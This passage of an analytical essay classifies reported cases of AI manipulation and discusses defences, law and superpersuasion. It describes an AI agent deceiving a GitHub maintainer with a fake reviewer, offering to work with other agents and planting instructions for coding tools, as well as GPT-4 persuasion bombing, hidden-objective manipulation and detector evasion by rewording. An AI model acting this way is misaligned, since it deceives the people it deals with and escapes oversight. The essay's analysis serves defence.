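|---|---|---|
| Duration | More than two years | About 34.5 hours in the main case |
| Reputation built first | Over 500 patches in several projects | None; the account was new |
| False identities | Additional personas pressing for new maintainers | A fake reviewer and invented email senders |
| What the maintainer was asked to do | Share control of the project | Approve one change |
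| Result | The backdoor reached public releases | The maintainer refused |

(The number of patches comes from *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).)

The dates also make it very unlikely that a language model was running the campaign, although nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) places the pressure on the maintainer in May and June 2022, before the cut-off at the end of that year.

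In both cases, someone used false identities to make a request look as if it had independent support. A person could have done everything the agent did to the maintainer in a day and a half, and the people behind XZ Utils did it better because they were patient. We can say with high confidence that the agent used a known tactic within human range.

AISI calls the behaviour "new", and Scientific American repeats its phrase "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". These descriptions are reasonable if they mean the behaviour is new for AI models. AISI had never seen a model target real people with social engineering, and nobody had told this one to deceive anyone. The incident is therefore evidence of a new willingness or ability in AI models to use an old tactic.

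The agent also took some less familiar actions. It left messages offering to work with other agents, and it hid instructions where it expected programmers' AI tools to read them. Those instructions targeted machines, so they fall outside a definition of manipulation that requires a human target. Humans had also been tricking language models with planted instructions since at least 2022.

### Consultants who questioned the answer

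In the next case, reported by MIT Sloan, employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When they tried to check its work by questioning its suggestions, it often responded with more persuasion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the model answered consultants' challenges by intensifying its appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, even when it was wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded people with data and analyses they hadn't requested. Stackpole gives the number of consultants as 244, while MIT Sloan says the study tracked 72 and logged 4,339 prompts. The smaller group may be the people whose conversations the researchers analysed in detail.

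Aristotle described the same three appeals in the fourth century BC. Overwhelming someone with documents is also an old tactic, which lawyers sometimes use just before a trial. But GPT-4 can produce pages of plausible analysis in seconds, while a human consultant would need hours. This case is therefore closest to a known tactic carried out at superhuman volume. It resembles the case of an AI that wins debates by making many factual claims, except that here some of the output defended mistakes.

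Confidence is only moderate because Aristotle's categories are so broad that even an unfamiliar sequence of replies could fit them. The published descriptions also don't include human colleagues who defended the same wrong analysis, some of whom might have escalated in the same way, though more slowly.

Some of this may not have been manipulation, either. Giving a doubtful colleague more evidence is honest if the evidence is relevant and true. It becomes manipulative when the evidence is false, or when there is so much of it that the person gives up checking.

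### A hidden objective with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI system needs to be given human manipulation tactics. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden objective to steer people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies from psychology and social science.

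Participants imagined themselves in three situations, either choosing products or dealing with emotional problems. They rated four options before and after talking to the AI for at least ten turns. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

| | Helpful version | Hidden objective only | Hidden objective and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
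| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(These figures come from the results section. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases.)

The list of strategies had no significant effect beyond that of the hidden objective. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy, a model told to use manipulative tactics was no more successful than one that had only a hidden goal.

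The strategies may still have had some effect. The percentages for purchases are consistent with groups of 38 people who each made three decisions. With groups that small, the list could have raised or lowered the true rate by more than 10 percentage points without the study detecting it. The list's effect on ratings was also mixed. Compared with the helpful version, the hidden objective alone raised ratings of the harmful product by 0.48 standard deviations, and adding the list increased this to 0.68. For emotional problems, the list reduced the effect from 0.56 to 0.34.

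The result also doesn't show that manipulation works without tactics, because both manipulative versions had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and then choose a strategy. GPT-4o's training data presumably covered guilt trips and false urgency, so the list may only have repeated what the model had already learned. All three versions also had information about the participant's personality, so the study can't show what tailoring contributed.

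The version with the list used familiar tactics almost by definition. Its most common strategy for emotional problems was "pleasure induction", at 45.8% of replies, and it used urgency and made-up information more often when discussing purchases. Sabour and colleagues' category for anything else covered 2.9% of replies about emotional problems and 1.4% of those about purchases. The researchers examined these replies and found that they mostly reassured people and agreed with what they already believed, which are also familiar tactics.

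This version can be classified with moderate confidence as a known tactic within human range. The version without the list is harder to judge because the paper's strategy counts don't cover it. It probably used much the same tactics, but its equal success is weak evidence of that, so it should stay unclassified until somebody labels its replies.

### The verdicts and the cases nobody reports

| Case | Nearest human precedent | Execution | Verdict | Confidence |
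|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards timed to favour one square | Occasional rewards; burying bad news | Probably superhuman | Recombination | Moderate |
| Rare shapes moved towards the end | Long timeshare presentations | Within human range | Known | Moderate |
| Early repayments in an investment game | The convincer in a long con | Within human range | Known | High |
| Well-timed lies in a trivia team | Double agents who mix truth and lies | Probably within human range | Known | Moderate |
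| Pluribus's donk bets | Amateurs' donk bets | Superhuman | Known | High |
| Subtly altered pictures | Subliminal advertising (a weak match) | Superhuman | New in kind | Low |
| Invented histories on Reddit | *A Gay Girl in Damascus* | Within an organised group's range | Known | High |
| Fake reviewer on GitHub | The XZ Utils campaign | Within human range | Known | High |
| Escalating arguments with consultants | Aristotle's three appeals; burying someone in paper | Superhuman | Known | Moderate |
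| Hidden objective with a list of strategies | The strategies on the list | Within human range | Known | Moderate |
| Hidden objective without the list | Unknown | Unknown | Unclassified | – |

The recombination and the only tactic that may be new in kind both came from optimisation. None of the studies or incidents involving language models produced a clear example of either. There are only four of these, so they are weak evidence of how often language models invent tactics. Even if half of all cases involved a new tactic, a random sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

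The sample also over-represents familiar tactics, because people can only report manipulation they notice, and they are better at noticing tactics they recognise. Suppose that language models manipulate people in 1,000 conversations and use a new tactic in 100 of them. If people report 20% of the familiar cases and 1% of the new ones, there will be 180 reports of familiar tactics and one of a new tactic. New tactics would then make up 10% of the cases but only about 0.6% of the reports.

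The experiment by Sabour and colleagues offers slight evidence of this bias. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the AI had ulterior motives, but among those who had discussed purchases, about 29% mentioned signs of them when the AI had the list of strategies, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden objective. Recognised tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective. But these were only 11 and 5 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

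How a case is discovered also affects what it can reveal. AISI discovered its incident because security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. This kind of detection is less biased than relying on complaints because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the tactic. But it might have missed an agent that manipulated people over an ordinary connection. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That search could find more fake reviewers, but it may well miss tactics that don't resemble them.

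On Reddit, the AI accounts argued with people for months before the researchers themselves told the moderators. Public discussion then focused mostly on the accounts that posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, because anyone can see what is wrong with that. A comment that influenced readers in an unfamiliar way would have attracted much less attention.

For the optimised programs, the selection of which results get published probably works in the opposite direction. A program that finds a strange and effective move makes a better paper than one that finds nothing, so optimisation likely produces something new less often than the published cases suggest.

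None of this weakens the individual verdicts. The fake reviewer on GitHub, for example, has a human precedent regardless of how AISI found it. But the table can't show how common new tactics are, especially in conversations that nobody thought were worth reporting.

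## What each verdict implies for risk

A tactic can be new and almost harmless, or thousands of years old and ruinous. The number of people it harms depends on how many it reaches, how often it works and how many attempts the defences stop:

$$V = N \times s \times (1 - b)$$

Here *V* is the number of victims, *N* is the number of people the manipulator tries to contact, *s* is the success rate among those the attempt reaches, and *b* is the share of attempts that defences block.

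Suppose an AI system sends a familiar scam to 1,000,000 people. The scam would work on 0.5% of them, but filters block 90% of the messages, leaving 500 victims. Another system tries a new kind of tactic on 1,000 people. It works on 20% of them and nothing blocks it, so it has 200 victims. At that rate, the new tactic would have more victims than the scam after reaching more than 2,500 people. If it reached 100,000 before anyone found a defence, it would have 20,000 victims.

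The formula leaves out how much each victim loses. If the scam costs each of its 500 victims £20 and the new tactic costs each of its 200 victims £5,000, the scam's victims lose £10,000 in total and the new tactic's victims lose £1 million. The three factors also affect one another, since a tactic that reaches more people becomes better known and may become less effective.

A tactic is therefore not dangerous just because it is new, but knowing whether it is new helps defenders decide which factor to reduce and how.

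| | Known tactic, superhuman execution | Recombination | New in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Number of people reached | Success rate, if the parts strengthen one another | No specific defence at first |
| Can targets recognise it? | Yes, if they notice it | Often the parts, but not the whole | Perhaps only its results |
| Do detectors trained on past cases catch it? | Often, but rewording can get past them | If one of the parts looks suspicious | Only by luck |
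| Could tests have foreseen it? | Yes | In principle, but there are too many combinations to try | Only tests that measure outcomes |
| How fast can others copy it? | The tactic at once, the scale only with resources | As soon as someone writes down the steps | Slowly until someone explains it, then perhaps very fast |
| Best-fitting defence | Limits on volume and checks on identity | Tests of combinations | Monitoring of outcomes |

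### Known tactics at superhuman scale

People are better prepared for familiar tactics. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, then use this knowledge to cope with later attempts. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about marketers' goals. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, most studies find that this knowledge makes people more guarded and less favourable to the marketer, but the results vary considerably.

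The knowledge only helps someone who notices the tactic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the people who used this chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored.

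In this experiment, a warning didn't help much. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. The difference from the result without the warning and labels could be due to chance.

Knowing about a tactic may change what people think of the persuader more than it changes what they do. A meta-analysis by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, covering 61 papers, found that disclosing sponsorship increased resistance and lowered opinions of the brand. In *Sensed but Not Told*, people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been adapting to their bodily signals, but the effect on their attitudes was less clear. Everyone learned this halfway through, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings. When the e-book researchers revealed which titles were sponsored,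 the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by only about 5 percentage points.

The past cases used to train detectors usually include something similar to a known tactic, but an AI system can keep rewording it. If a filter blocks 90% of wordings, a system that tries 22 unrelated ones on its own test accounts has about a 90% chance of finding one that gets through, and it can then send that version to everybody. A detector based on the tactic's steps instead of its wording is harder to evade in this way.

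Developers can prepare for known tactics by writing a test for each one. But a test that examines one conversation at a time may miss what many copies of a model can do together. Each account in a fake crowd may behave like an ordinary, polite user, so developers also need to test groups of accounts.

Anyone can copy a familiar tactic, but using it at the same scale takes computing power, accounts and an audience. Researchers who tested AI models against champion debaters, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), say AI persuasion could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful or, if it becomes cheap, help small charities and people who represent themselves in court. Concentration seems more likely if everyone can rent a good model but only a few companies control access to an audience.

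Volume limits and identity checks work even if nobody recognises the tactic. A platform can cap how many strangers a new account may contact, or check that each account belongs to a different person. In the scam example, cutting contacts to 100,000 reduces the victims from 500 to 50, the same reduction as improving the filter from 90% to 99%.

These limits have drawbacks. Restricting the AI's speed and message length removed its lead over coached debaters, but similar restrictions would make a chatbot less useful for honest purposes. Identity checks can endanger whistleblowers and others who need to stay anonymous. Caps on contacting strangers do nothing about a companion app, because its users start the conversations.

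### Recombinations

A person may recognise every part of a recombined tactic and still miss what the parts do together. For example, the hypothetical chatbot gets a user to write down reasons for a purchase and later presents them as a stranger's advice. Writing down reasons and reading other people's opinions are both sensible, so the user has no obvious cause for suspicion until they notice that the stranger's reasons resemble their own.

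Research on inoculation suggests that some resistance to familiar tactics might carry over to new combinations of them. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that hearing a weak attack on a belief, along with a rebuttal, helps people resist stronger attacks, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. He and his colleagues found that this method also gave some protection against arguments people hadn't heard before. But they studied arguments against widely held beliefs, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, and resistance to a series of manipulative steps may work differently.

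To prepare people for recombined tactics, teachers would need to show them the whole sequence. Banks already do this when they describe a fraud from the first phone call to the request to move money into a "safe account". A customer who knows the sequence can hang up halfway through, even if nothing the caller has said so far is suspicious by itself.

A detector that scores each message separately has a similar weakness. If it raises an alarm at a score of 0.8, it will miss a manipulative conversation of ten messages that each score 0.3, however harmful they are together. The detector has to score the whole conversation, and sometimes several accounts at once.

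Developers can test combinations in advance, but the number grows quickly. A list of 40 techniques gives 1,560 ordered pairs and nearly 79 million ordered sequences of five, if none is repeated. Software engineers often handle this problem by testing every pair of settings, since many faults appear when only two settings coincide. Developers could try every pair of techniques on simulated users and then study the most effective ones with volunteers, under safeguards. They could also train a program to search for longer sequences, as researchers did in the choice game with two squares. Either approach would miss combinations that affect real people but not simulated ones.

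A recombination is easy to copy once somebody has written down the steps. A tactic that adapts its schedule to each person's history is harder to copy, because the imitator also needs the program that does the adapting.

Defenders may not need to block the whole sequence. In the earlier example, 30% of people bought the product when the chatbot combined the two steps. A rule against presenting a user's words as somebody else's would bring that down to about 13% or 14%, the rates for the separate steps. Chatbots could still ask for reasons and pass on genuine advice. Tests of combinations are useful partly because they show which step to remove.

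### Tactics that are new in kind

Nobody can have learned to recognise a tactic that no one has used before. A target may still notice the result, such as having spent far more than they intended. General scepticism may also help, because someone can ask what is missing from a message without knowing which tactic it uses. Nelson et al., who write about teaching people to resist advertising, describe consumers who noticed that a message left out information about health effects.

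Rules that delay a decision don't depend on recognizing the tactic either. Many countries let consumers cancel certain purchases within a fixed period, and somebody who has to wait a day before sending a large sum can talk to a friend first. A delay works against any tactic, old or new, whose effect wears off quickly, but it would do little against an attachment that has grown over months.

A detector trained on past cases has no examples of a new tactic. It may raise an alarm by luck, perhaps because one account sends thousands of messages, but each message could look ordinary. Developers can't write a test for a tactic they don't know about, but they can give a model a goal and measure whether the people it talks to make different choices from a control group. This comparison could reveal the influence before anyone identifies the tactic.

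After release, companies can run the same comparison continuously. They give a small random group of users an older or simpler version of the product and compare how much each group spends, how long people stay and how many later regret it. Detecting small effects requires large groups. If 1% of users normally make a large purchase and a new tactic raises this to 1.2%, a company needs about 43,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular app has enough users for this, but a university laboratory usually can't recruit that many people.

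The company should measure what people do as well as what they say they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI models could get people to sign petitions and give to charity, but changes in attitude didn't correlate with those actions. A company that tracked only opinions could miss a tactic that gets people to give away their savings.

The main obstacle to monitoring is access. Companies often keep records of conversations, and outsiders can set up test accounts. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), an opinion article, is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that watchdogs can't police messages that only one person sees. But a test account won't have years of someone's private history, and a company that profits from a tactic has little reason to look for it. Independent auditors would need access to the outcomes, and probably to the instructions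 given to the model.

Early detection is especially valuable if a tactic spreads by copying. Suppose a new tactic works on 20% of the people it reaches. It reaches 1,000 people in its first week, then twice as many new people each week as the week before. Stopping it after five weeks leaves 6,200 victims, while stopping it after seven leaves 25,400.

Explaining the tactic to the public can speed up the copying, because other manipulators can learn how to use it from a clear warning. Security researchers often handle this problem by telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that the maker can fix it first. Developers can also change their models in private, but nobody can fix human psychology that way, because people can't learn to resist a tactic without being told something about it.

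### The cost of getting the verdict wrong

If analysts wrongly call a tactic new, they may spend weeks studying it when an ordinary spam filter would have stopped it. The mistake also lets the company responsible claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. If analysts wrongly call a tactic old, it may spread while they rely on defences that don't work.

The two mistakes can have very different costs. Suppose that analysts wrongly call the familiar scam new and don't switch on the usual filter until 100,000 messages have gone out. That adds 450 victims. If they wrongly call the new tactic old, and it reaches 100,000 people instead of 1,000, the mistake adds 19,800. Analysts who want to minimise the expected number of victims should treat a tactic as new if its probability of being new is greater than:

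$$\frac{450}{450 + 19{,}800} \approx 2.2\%$$

A failed search for precedents could easily meet this threshold. In the earlier example, about 14% of the tactics for which a search found no precedent were actually new. But the threshold depends entirely on the assumed consequences of a wrong verdict. If the new tactic couldn't spread beyond its first 1,000 targets, calling it old would add no victims, and analysts would have no reason to treat it differently from an old one.

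An organisation can often avoid the choice by switching on the usual filter and monitoring outcomes at the same time. But close monitoring takes money and staff. An organisation with a thousand suspicious tactics to check will have to decide which ones to watch, and should consider how fast each could spread and how much each victim could lose, as well as whether the tactic seems new.

### What the EU bans

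The European Union AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't require proof that a technique is new. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the version of the ban that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The final version, which has applied since February 2025, has the same basic structure. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

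An AI system that used a guilt trip could therefore break the law, even though people have used guilt trips for centuries. A system that used a new trick to make people prefer blue wallpaper probably wouldn't, because it would cause no significant harm. Novelty could still affect how easy a case is to prove. A regulator can draw on decades of research to show how false urgency impairs judgement, but would probably need a new experiment to show the same for a tactic nobody had studied.

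Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of "subliminal" that includes cases where people are unlikely to know how the influence works. Under that definition, most tactics that are new in kind would qualify, since nobody would know how they worked. Much ordinary advertising would also qualify, but the requirement of significant harm would exclude most of it.

They also criticise the draft for protecting behaviour but not preferences. A companion app might gradually change what someone wants without affecting any particular decision until years later, when the connection would be hard to prove. And they warn against listing the psychological traits that AI systems mustn't exploit, because researchers haven't discovered all of them and the list would soon be out of date. A list of banned tactics would have the same problem.

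### How far could influence go?

Some people worry about superpersuasion, an ability to influence people far beyond that of the best human persuaders. The term covers two very different possibilities. One is mass charisma, where an AI system is as compelling as a cult leader and can adapt its approach to each of a million followers. This would be a known tactic with superhuman execution. The other is control by incomprehensible means, such as a string of words that makes people act against everything they care about, which would be new in kind.

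The argument that AI could have mass charisma starts with the extraordinary influence some people already have over others. Each charismatic leader appeals only to certain people, so a system that could imitate whichever leader suited each listener might influence far more people than any one leader did. Some chatbot users have also adopted delusions that their chatbots encouraged, even though today's systems are far from all-powerful.

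Sceptics reply that charisma depends heavily on circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could help their sick son. Leaders also offer things a chatbot can't easily provide, such as jobs, status and company. And people adapt, so a style that persuades them this year may just sound like a chatbot next year.

There is less evidence for control by incomprehensible means. A brain is a physical system, so some input might in principle produce almost any action. The altered pictures described earlier show that machines can find ways to influence perception that people wouldn't think of, but those pictures had only small effects on a simple judgement. To control a particular person, a system would probably need to know far more about their brain than a conversation reveals. Greater intelligence doesn't always make up for limited means, just as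 the best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and two pawns.

Evolution may have left AI less room to improve on human persuasion than on human mathematics, because people have been persuading and resisting one another for as long as they have had language, while our ancestors had little need for mathematics. This is a better argument against new mechanisms than against superhuman scale, since our ancestors never had to resist a persuader that could hold a million private conversations at once.

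Sceptics also point out that training needs a measure of success, and it is hard to measure whether a conversation has changed someone's deepest convictions. This objection is weaker for commercial manipulation, because a company can measure purchases and time spent in an app within hours, for millions of people.

People disagree about superpersuasion partly because they define persuasion differently. Someone who counts bribery and blackmail as persuasion will find superpersuasion more plausible than someone who thinks only of clever arguments. An AI system with money to offer or stolen secrets to reveal could get people to do a great deal without being unusually eloquent.

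### Why laboratory effects may not appear in the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no effects of AI persuasion in elections, though we might expect some if AI systems already out-persuade champion debaters. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Of those who replied, between 10% and 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would lead to 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations.

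The formula at the start explains how this can fit with the laboratory results. Experiments measure the success rate among people who have agreed to take part in a conversation, while a campaign first has to get people's attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same argument and cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI instead of 10,000 with traditional methods, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage.

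Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But these advertisements are fixed messages, and the experiments found that conversation works better. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and an error of four points would have hidden a 0.2-point Republican gain from the advertisements.

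Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. The report is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about 2026 models, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI systems fall between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include deception, building relationships and influencing crowds. Because this estimate covers such a wide range of skills, it doesn't contradict the finding that AI models beat professionals in a short written debate.

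Experiments can also underestimate what AI systems can do. Linch notes that OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written in the style of r/changemyview, and GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the secret experiment on the real forum, where the AI invented life stories, its accounts reportedly ranked at the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, and the second comes from research that was never peer reviewed. But ethical rules usually prevent researchers from letting an AI deceive people so freely, and real manipulators lie.

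Larger models might not change the risk much if size is their only advantage. In a study described by Bocconi University, small models already matched humans at writing single persuasive messages, which suggests that extra size may bring little benefit. The researchers neither trained the models specifically to persuade nor tested long conversations, so this limit may apply only to single messages from models without that training.

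The difficulty of getting attention is most reassuring about unsolicited messages from strangers, and much less so about companions and assistants, whose users open the app and ask for advice. The e-book chatbot didn't have to interrupt anyone, and 61.2% of its users chose a sponsored book. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, so the lack of a visible effect there is weak evidence about manipulation by a chatbot that someone already trusts.

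### Does human training data impose human limits?

Learning from human text may not prevent language models from manipulating people better than humans do. The opposing argument has two steps: a model trained on human tactics will use only human tactics, and a system that uses only human tactics can have only human levels of influence.

The second step fails even if the first is correct. Learning from people may limit the kinds of tactic a system uses, but it doesn't limit how often, how quickly or on how many people the system uses them. A model has also learned from far more manipulators than anyone could meet. Suppose there are 20 familiar tactics, each of which works on a different 3% of the population. A person who has mastered two can influence 6% of people, while a system that has mastered all 20 and always knows which to use can influence 60%. Real tactics overlap and no system chooses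 perfectly, but a system could still have much more influence than any individual while using only familiar tactics.

Training on reward weakens the first step too. Developers commonly reward a model for good responses and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model's behaviour follows this rule:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *π<sub>0</sub>(y)* is the probability of response *y* before this training, *π(y)* is its probability afterwards, *r(y)* is the reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model uses an odd tactic once in 10,000 responses before training, and the tactic earns 10*β* more reward than anything else it does. Training raises the tactic's odds by a factor of *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, so the model then uses it about 69% of the time. A tactic could therefore be almost absent from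 human text and still become the model's usual approach.

The model's starting behavior still matters. If it would use a tactic only once in a billion conversations, 10 million training conversations have about a 1% chance of including it. But the model might reach the tactic gradually. If a slightly unusual phrase earns more reward, the model will use it more often and produce stranger variations, some of which may earn even more. Breeders produced the dachshund from wolves in much the same way, by selecting small changes over many generations.

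AlphaGo could go beyond human habits partly because it could play millions of games against itself. Practicing manipulation on people is harder, because they respond slowly and may object to being experimented on. But developers can use simulated people instead, as in the choice game, and a popular chatbot can collect reactions from millions of real users every day.

A developer who expects a model to use only familiar tactics should check what the model was rewarded for, and for how long. That expectation is fairly reasonable for a model trained only to predict text, but less so for one trained for months with rewards for keeping users in an app.
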